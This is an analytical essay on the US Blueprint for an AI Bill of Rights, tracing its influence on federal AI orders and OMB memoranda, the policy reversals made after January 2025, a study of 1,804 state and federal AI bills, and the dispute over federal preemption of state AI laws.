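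Much of the work began before the Blueprint was published, so the Blueprint could not have prompted it. The health department published an AI strategy in January 2021, and a Pentagon advisory board had proposed ethical principles for AI in 2019. Treasury appointed an official for responsible AI in December 2022, but did so to comply with an order from Trump's first term. ChatGPT, released eight weeks after the Blueprint, gave departments another reason to act.

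Lage and colleagues were cautious about causal claims, noting that officials who follow an advisory office's advice have no reason to say so in public records, and that a proper answer would need extensive interviews. Their method would also miss any influence during the drafting, since a department that took an idea from a draft in mid-2022 would appear to have had it first. They did not systematically study independent agencies such as the EEOC, and their assessment covered the first year, before M-24-10.

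Friedler and Selbst compare the language of the Blueprint and M-24-10 to argue that the Blueprint "fed directly into" the memorandum. Friedler co-wrote the Blueprint and contributed to the memorandum, so she is well placed to know but also has a stake in the answer. The documents mostly support their claim. Biden's order told OMB to derive practices from the Blueprint, and the memorandum's definition of rights-impacting AI closely resembles the Blueprint's impact test. But Congress had already told OMB in 2020 to write guidance on government AI, so some memorandum was coming anyway, and NIST's framework was also a source. M-24-10 itself mentions the Blueprint only as one place where agencies might look for further good practices.

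*Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues, 2024), a working paper that Venkatasubramanian wrote with researchers at Harvard, overstates the Blueprint's influence in its abstract. The abstract lists the EU's AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and OMB's guidance, "all of which built on the Blueprint". This cannot be true of the AI Act as a whole, because the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before the Blueprint was published. In the paper's introduction, the claim covers only the American documents.

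I think the two accounts are compatible. There is little sign that departments acted on the Blueprint while it was only advice, but there is good evidence that the White House drew on it when writing instructions that agencies had to follow.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, described the Blueprint in much the same way on 9 December 2024, at an event run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to CSIS's transcript, *International AI Policy* (2024), Gregory Allen of CSIS asked him whether the administration had changed course, after a panellist said that its Blueprint and executive order seemed to come from a different administration than its recent memorandum on AI and national security. Buchanan started with the Blueprint, and Allen interrupted: "It was a white paper, nonbinding document." Buchanan agreed. He credited Nelson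 and her team with setting out an aspiration before ChatGPT, and said that the executive order had made much of it more concrete, with a narrower scope.

Buchanan also argued that "you can go faster when you go safer", using the railways as his example. Venkatasubramanian had already made nearly the same argument about seat belts to ask for a law, whereas Buchanan was defending a light-touch approach that relied mostly on standards rather than regulation.

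### The case he put to senators

Venkatasubramanian made that request at a Senate forum on innovation on 24 October 2023, six days before Biden signed Executive Order 14110. A year earlier he had advised people not to wait for Congress. The two views are consistent, but he now had a reason to think companies would not do enough by themselves.

Venkatasubramanian told the senators that people who set equity against innovation were offering "a false choice". He said research on bias had produced tools for measuring and reducing it, including a method of his own in software that IBM distributes. Developers could use the same tools to check that a system works equally well for groups not defined by race or gender. He also cited the census, where privacy technology lets analysts draw conclusions from the data without exposing individuals.

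His 2024 paper is less optimistic. Oesterling and colleagues write that making a system fairer or more private generally reduces its accuracy. Differential privacy, a standard privacy method, adds random noise so that an outsider cannot tell whether a particular person's data went into a model, and they report that the loss of accuracy is often greater for larger models. The paper is also in some tension with his EEOC testimony, in which he said that models that are simple, or come with accurate explanations, are likely to be more accurate and less prone to unequal results. Oesterling and colleagues report that simple models may be less accurate than complex ones, and that making a model fairer often means making it more complex.

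Researchers can invent better methods even if each one gives up some accuracy. This supports a weaker version of his claim, that trying to protect people can lead to useful inventions. But a company choosing between two models this year may still face the choice he called false.

Venkatasubramanian said companies hold back because one that pays for careful testing can lose out in the short term to a rival that doesn't, and because waiting is safer when nobody knows what rules Washington will make. He said he had heard this repeatedly from executives, engineers and compliance staff, but he gave no names or numbers, and people whose companies have done little have an obvious reason to blame the lack of rules. He also accused companies of having "sat on their hands" and of firing staff who tried to do better. Federal departments have no competitors, yet there is still little sign that they acted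 on the Blueprint before anyone required it. This suggests that competition is not the full explanation, but it supports his remedy.

He also told the senators that it was not enough for a product's makers to "self-evaluate", and that they should show their work to an independent authority or to someone accountable to the public. He responded to companies' fears about trade secrets by saying that the makers of cars, planes and drugs already do this without losing theirs.

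M-24-10 met this standard only in part. OMB required an "independent" evaluation, but the agency's own chief AI officer or oversight board could do it, as long as the reviewer had not been directly involved in developing the system. Agencies answer to the public in a way that companies do not, and they had to publish their inventories and summaries of their waivers. But the chief AI officer was also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, and so was not the outside examiner Venkatasubramanian had in mind.

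### Where the principles conflict

Oesterling and colleagues surveyed the research as it stood in 2024, going through the Blueprint one principle at a time to find methods that developers could use and gaps that remained. Some gaps were technical, such as methods for making a model "unlearn" a person's data, which had guarantees for only a few types of model. Others concerned how people respond to explanations, which could mislead them. One study had found that providing explanations, even wrong ones, could raise trust in a system almost tenfold. Someone who trusts a system that much may never ask for the human alternative that the Blueprint also promises.

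The paper also describes a conflict between fairness and privacy. Suppose a landlord's screening software has records on 1,000 past tenants, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority. It misjudges 5% of the majority, or 45 people, and 35% of the minority, or 35 people. The overall error rate is 8%, or 80 people, which may look acceptable. To discover that the error rate is seven times higher for the minority, the company has to know who belongs to which group. But under the privacy principle it should collect only the data it strictly needs, and many tenants would rather not disclose their ethnicity.

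The company could reply that it needs the data to test for discrimination. That is a reasonable reading of the Blueprint, and it removes part of the conflict. The right to delete data, which the Blueprint also supports, is harder to deal with. If 60 of the 100 minority tenants use that right, the company has only 40 records left from which to learn about that group, and the software may get even worse for minority tenants who apply later.

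The paper recommends testing for such conflicts and reporting them openly, so that people can decide whether to use a system or ask for a human instead. This would help a tenant who has another flat to choose from, but it would not tell the company whether to put fairness or privacy first. The authors acknowledge that even choosing how much accuracy to give up for fairness raises political and ethical questions.

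## Policy reversals since January 2025 and the turn to the states

### The first week of Trump's second term

By January 2025, two executive orders and an OMB memorandum had turned parts of the Blueprint into duties for federal agencies. *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked both orders on 20 January, the day Donald Trump returned to office. Biden's main order on AI was one entry in a long list, and Trump opened with other complaints, writing that "diversity, equity, and inclusion" had corrupted federal institutions by replacing merit with a "divisive and dangerous preferential hierarchy". That made Biden's order on racial equity, which contained the Blueprint's definition of algorithmic discrimination, an obvious target.

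Three days later, Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He gave his advisers 180 days to write a new AI plan and OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10.

The Blueprint was not binding, so it did not need to be revoked. Its web page remains in the National Archives' copy of Biden's White House site. The Archives keep such a copy whenever a president leaves office.

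Much of Biden's other work also outlasted his orders. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the revocation nullified his main AI order but did not address what agencies had already done under it. By then, agencies had finished most of the reports and recommendations he had asked for. In IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, Shaundra Watson of the software trade group BSA said she expected these to stay unless agencies made an effort to replace them. The revocation did stop work on proposed rules and end the requirement for companies to give the government their safety test results.

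### What OMB kept and what it cut

OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. The old memorandum had remained in place for about ten weeks after the order behind it was revoked.

Friedler and Selbst compared the two texts and found that OMB had cut the length by a third but kept most of the structure. Agencies still needed chief AI officers and public inventories of their systems, and they still had to stop using a system if it did not meet minimum practices. The definition of AI stayed the same, including the rule that no system is too simple to count. OMB merged "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one category, "high-impact" AI, which covers nearly the same systems. It dropped election systems from the list of uses it presumed to be high-impact, along with many uses in education, such as software that detects cheating or influences admissions.

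The cuts fell unevenly on the Blueprint's five principles.

| Blueprint principle | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Test before use, monitor afterwards, stop if the system does not comply | Kept, in less detail |
| Algorithmic discrimination protections | Reduce unlawful discrimination, harmful bias and losses of equity | Look for harmful effects, including possible breaches of civil rights law, "where feasible", and make "appropriate" mitigations |
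| Data privacy | Never a focus | Include possible breaches of privacy law in the same checks |
| Notice and explanation | Notify people whom the AI affects negatively | Individual notice removed, public inventories kept |
| Human alternatives, consideration and fallback | Let people opt out, and offer human review and a remedy | Opt-out removed, appeals and remedies kept |

Under M-25-21, an agency that uses a model to choose which benefit claims to investigate for fraud must still test the model, assess its impact, get an independent review and train the staff. A family that loses its payments can still appeal. But OMB no longer requires the agency to tell the family that a model was involved, and people who don't know this are unlikely to challenge the model. The Blueprint describes a similar case, in which an older person lost home care and the lawyer learned of the algorithm only in court.

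The change on discrimination is harder to interpret. Merging the two categories made some passages redundant, so OMB may have cut them only to save words. Friedler and Selbst think the weakening was deliberate, because the words "equity" and "bias" disappeared and because OMB now mentions only effects that may already be illegal. Trump has also taken a narrow view of what is illegal, writing in another executive order that disparate-impact liability "violates our Constitution". The Blueprint's definition of discrimination covered disparate impact, which means that a practice harms one group more than another without good reason, even if nobody intended it. If the fraud model wrongly flagged one ethnic group twice as often because of where its members live, disparate impact would probably be the only kind of discrimination anyone could show.

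Friedler and Selbst argue that so much survived because a large government needs what they call "intermediate instruments". Whichever party is in power, an official cannot act on a principle like fairness without knowing whom to appoint, what to test and what to report. They also mention staff continuity. Lynne Parker, a senior OSTP official in Trump's second term, had also worked there under Biden and co-wrote a 2022 post about the office's AI work, including the forthcoming Blueprint.

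The law also helps explain what OMB kept. Congress ordered the guidance in 2020, and in 2022 it told OMB to draw on the principles in an executive order from Trump's first term, which Biden never revoked. Congress also required the inventories. Friedler and Selbst point out that OMB could not drop civil rights entirely because the 2020 law and Trump's order both mention them. Individual notice and the opt-out came from the Blueprint and seem to have had no comparable protection once Biden's order was gone. But the law does not explain everything OMB kept, because some details, such as the rule about simple systems, were not spelled out by Congress.

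Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, was less impressed by the continuity. In *Accelerating AI in the US Government*, she argued that Biden's OMB had used the government's buying power to improve the science of evaluating AI, which buyers need to compare systems. She thought Trump's OMB saw this science as an obstacle to adopting AI. Her objection is compatible with Friedler and Selbst's comparison, because an agency can keep the requirement to test while nobody works on better tests.

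A duty can also remain in force without achieving much. Agencies differed widely in the inventories they produced under M-24-10, which were due just after the 2024 election. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 229 uses of AI, 145 of which affected safety or rights, and took extensions for almost all of those 145. The assessments it did complete were thoughtful. For a model that predicts which veterans are at risk of suicide, it warned that doctors might rely too much on the score and admitted that the model's performance was getting worse over time. The Department of Justice listed 240 uses, 140 of which affected safety or rights, and took no extensions. It listed the key risks as "None" for every system in use that it had to assess, including biometric systems and ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire and is known for false alerts.

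Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix in 2022 that basic questions get basic answers. OMB later asked much better questions, but the Justice Department still gave a one-word answer. Getting a better one would have required a reviewer with the power to reject it.

### The "live experiment"

Venkatasubramanian told IAPP in January 2025 that he expected the revocation to embolden companies to pause adopting safety measures. He thought they might also resist working with safety institutes around the world, and that this could increase attempts to weaken the EU's guidance on its AI Act. He said the technology industry had long asked for lighter regulation while arguing that companies could adopt many AI governance principles voluntarily. He called the new situation a "live experiment" that would test this argument.

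Daniel Castro, who had called the Blueprint an insult to AI, predicted nearly the opposite in Roll Call's *Trump reboots AI policy*. He expected private companies to keep making sure their systems do not perpetuate biases, even if the federal government gave the issue less attention.

Neither prediction has been tested cleanly. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, while Meta refused. That is some evidence against a general retreat, but companies can use the code to show compliance with a binding law, so signing it was not purely voluntary. Aaron Tantleff, a technology lawyer, told Roll Call that his multinational clients were saying, "I can't not comply with EU laws." Another lawyer, Gerry Stegmaier, noted that American companies would still face legal consequences for decisions they made with AI, and expected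 the states to step up enforcement. A company that kept its safeguards after January 2025 may therefore have done so out of conviction, or because of legal pressure from the EU or a state attorney general.

The EU code also provides little evidence about the systems that most concerned the Blueprint's drafters. It applies to the makers of large general-purpose models, but a landlord's screening formula may come from a small vendor that has never dealt with a safety institute. Testing Venkatasubramanian's prediction for those systems would require following such vendors over time to see whether they still checked for unequal error rates when no rule required it.

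He discussed AI governance again on 30 September 2026, with his colleague Serena Booth, in *AI and public policy*, an episode of Brown University's podcast Trending Globally. The episode covered the "existential risks" and opportunities of AI, and the steps needed to govern it.

### Reading 1,804 bills

Venkatasubramanian's interest in state bills predates Trump's return. In 2022, he urged state legislators to adopt the Blueprint's principles. He directs Brown's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign (CNTR), which started its project on AI legislation in 2023, according to CNTR's launch post.

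The project's largest published study, *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), came out in January 2026. It analysed 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions, 1,564 from the states and 240 from Congress. Venkatasubramanian was one of its five authors, who came from Brown and the ACLU.

They searched a public database for bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 that contained terms such as "artificial intelligence" or "facial recognition". They then used a filter to remove bills that mentioned the subject only in passing, and left out budget bills and Puerto Rico's bills, which are generally in Spanish. The filter was not very strict, since any bill containing the words "artificial intelligence" could pass it. One of their examples of a bill on AI and education is a Texas resolution congratulating a high-school team on winning an agricultural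 contest.

Pham and colleagues then grouped the bills using topic modelling, a statistical method that sorts texts by the words that often occur together. A bill could belong to more than one group. The largest group, with 542 bills, dealt with generative AI and synthetic content such as deepfakes. A group of 531 concerned task forces to study AI. The group closest to the Blueprint, on consumer protection and the regulation of systems, had 319 bills, 288 of them in the states. Requirements in this group included audits, impact assessments and notice.

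The researchers looked for copied language by comparing every bill with three model bills, templates that outside groups write for legislators to adapt. They compared sentences of at least ten words and counted how many small edits would turn one into the other. A bill was "highly similar" to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences had a match of 80% or more. Twelve bills met this standard for a template by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, nine for one that the human resources company Workday had reportedly promoted, and four for one from the American Legislative Exchange Council. Bills resembling Workday's peaked in 2024, and the researchers suggest that press coverage and opposition may have helped end the trend.

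That makes at most 25 of 1,804 bills, so legislators were not simply copying these three templates. However, the method cannot detect reworded ideas, and the study did not compare the bills with the Blueprint, so it does not measure the Blueprint's influence on the states. The same software could search for the Blueprint's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which would at least find legislators who copied it closely.

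The researchers also looked for circular definitions. They drew each defined term as a point, with an arrow to every other term its definition used, and searched for loops. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, an existing law on credit reports and background checks, contains one. It defines a "consumer report" as information from a "consumer reporting agency", and a consumer reporting agency as a business that assembles information in order to provide consumer reports. Companies that trade in personal data have used these definitions to argue that some of the law's requirements do not apply to them, because they are not consumer reporting agencies selling consumer reports.

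Other loops are easier to fix. In the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in Congress, the definition of "process" depends on "personal data", which depends on "de-identified data", which depends on "process" again. Deleting the reference to personal data from the definition of "process" breaks the loop. Mapping the definitions can show a legislator's staff where a company might later find a loophole, though it does not settle the fights over definitions that Venkatasubramanian described in 2022.

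The centre opened its public database, the AISLE Portal, on 2 March 2026. It listed more than 5,000 bills, of which student evaluators had assessed about 100. For each bill, they answer 159 questions in six categories according to Brown University, or 158 in seven according to CNTR. The profile of a Hawaii bill to protect minors, for example, shows that the bill has many data protection provisions and would let people sue.

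"This is not advocacy," Venkatasubramanian said in The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers launch database breaking down world of AI legislation*. At the EEOC and in the Senate, by contrast, he asked for specific rules. Tomo Lazovich, who leads the portal's policy team, told The Brown Daily Herald that the team also wanted to think critically about "what should be in some of these bills". Choosing the portal's questions already involves some of that judgement, since somebody has to decide that bias deserves a category. The questions don't cover where a bill's ideas came from, so the portal doesn't measure the Blueprint's influence.

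### The dispute over preemption

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, would block the state-level route that Venkatasubramanian recommended in 2022. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Later that month, Trump's advisers published the AI Action Plan that he had ordered in January. They recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to send AI funding, and that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework.

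A second attempt in Congress to preempt state AI laws, through the annual defence bill, also failed. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against those laws instead. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered onerous. He singled out Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which is also the subject of the Blueprint's second principle. He argued that the law might force AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

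A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Eight days after the president's order on state AI laws, New York enacted the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026).

In March 2026, the White House published recommendations for a federal law that would preempt state AI rules and replace them with a "minimally burdensome" standard. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the administration defended the plan by citing the danger of "woke" laws in Democratic states, including Colorado and New York. In January 2025, Trump had accused Biden of imposing "onerous and unnecessary government control" and promised American dominance in AI. That same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek shook stock markets with a model that reportedly matched American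 ones at a fraction of the cost.

The argument about a patchwork of laws has some merit. A company that sells hiring software in thirty states may have to reconcile thirty definitions of a covered decision, which is harder for a small company than a large one. But counting bills exaggerates the problem. About 30% of the bills that Pham and colleagues studied focused on task forces. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025), only around 9% of the bills it tracked that year became law, and most of those concerned government use of AI or state investment rather than direct duties for companies. States were also moving away from broad laws like Colorado's towards narrower disclosure rules.

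The argument about China is strongest for rules that could slow the development of advanced models. It is much weaker for a rule that makes a landlord explain why software rejected a tenant, because that rule has little effect on how fast anyone can train a model.

Civil rights groups are not the only opponents of preemption. Jared Hayden argued in the subtitle of his brief for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, that state AI policies "reveal what Americans want". The March 2026 recommendations could displace those policies only if Congress agreed, and it had already declined twice.
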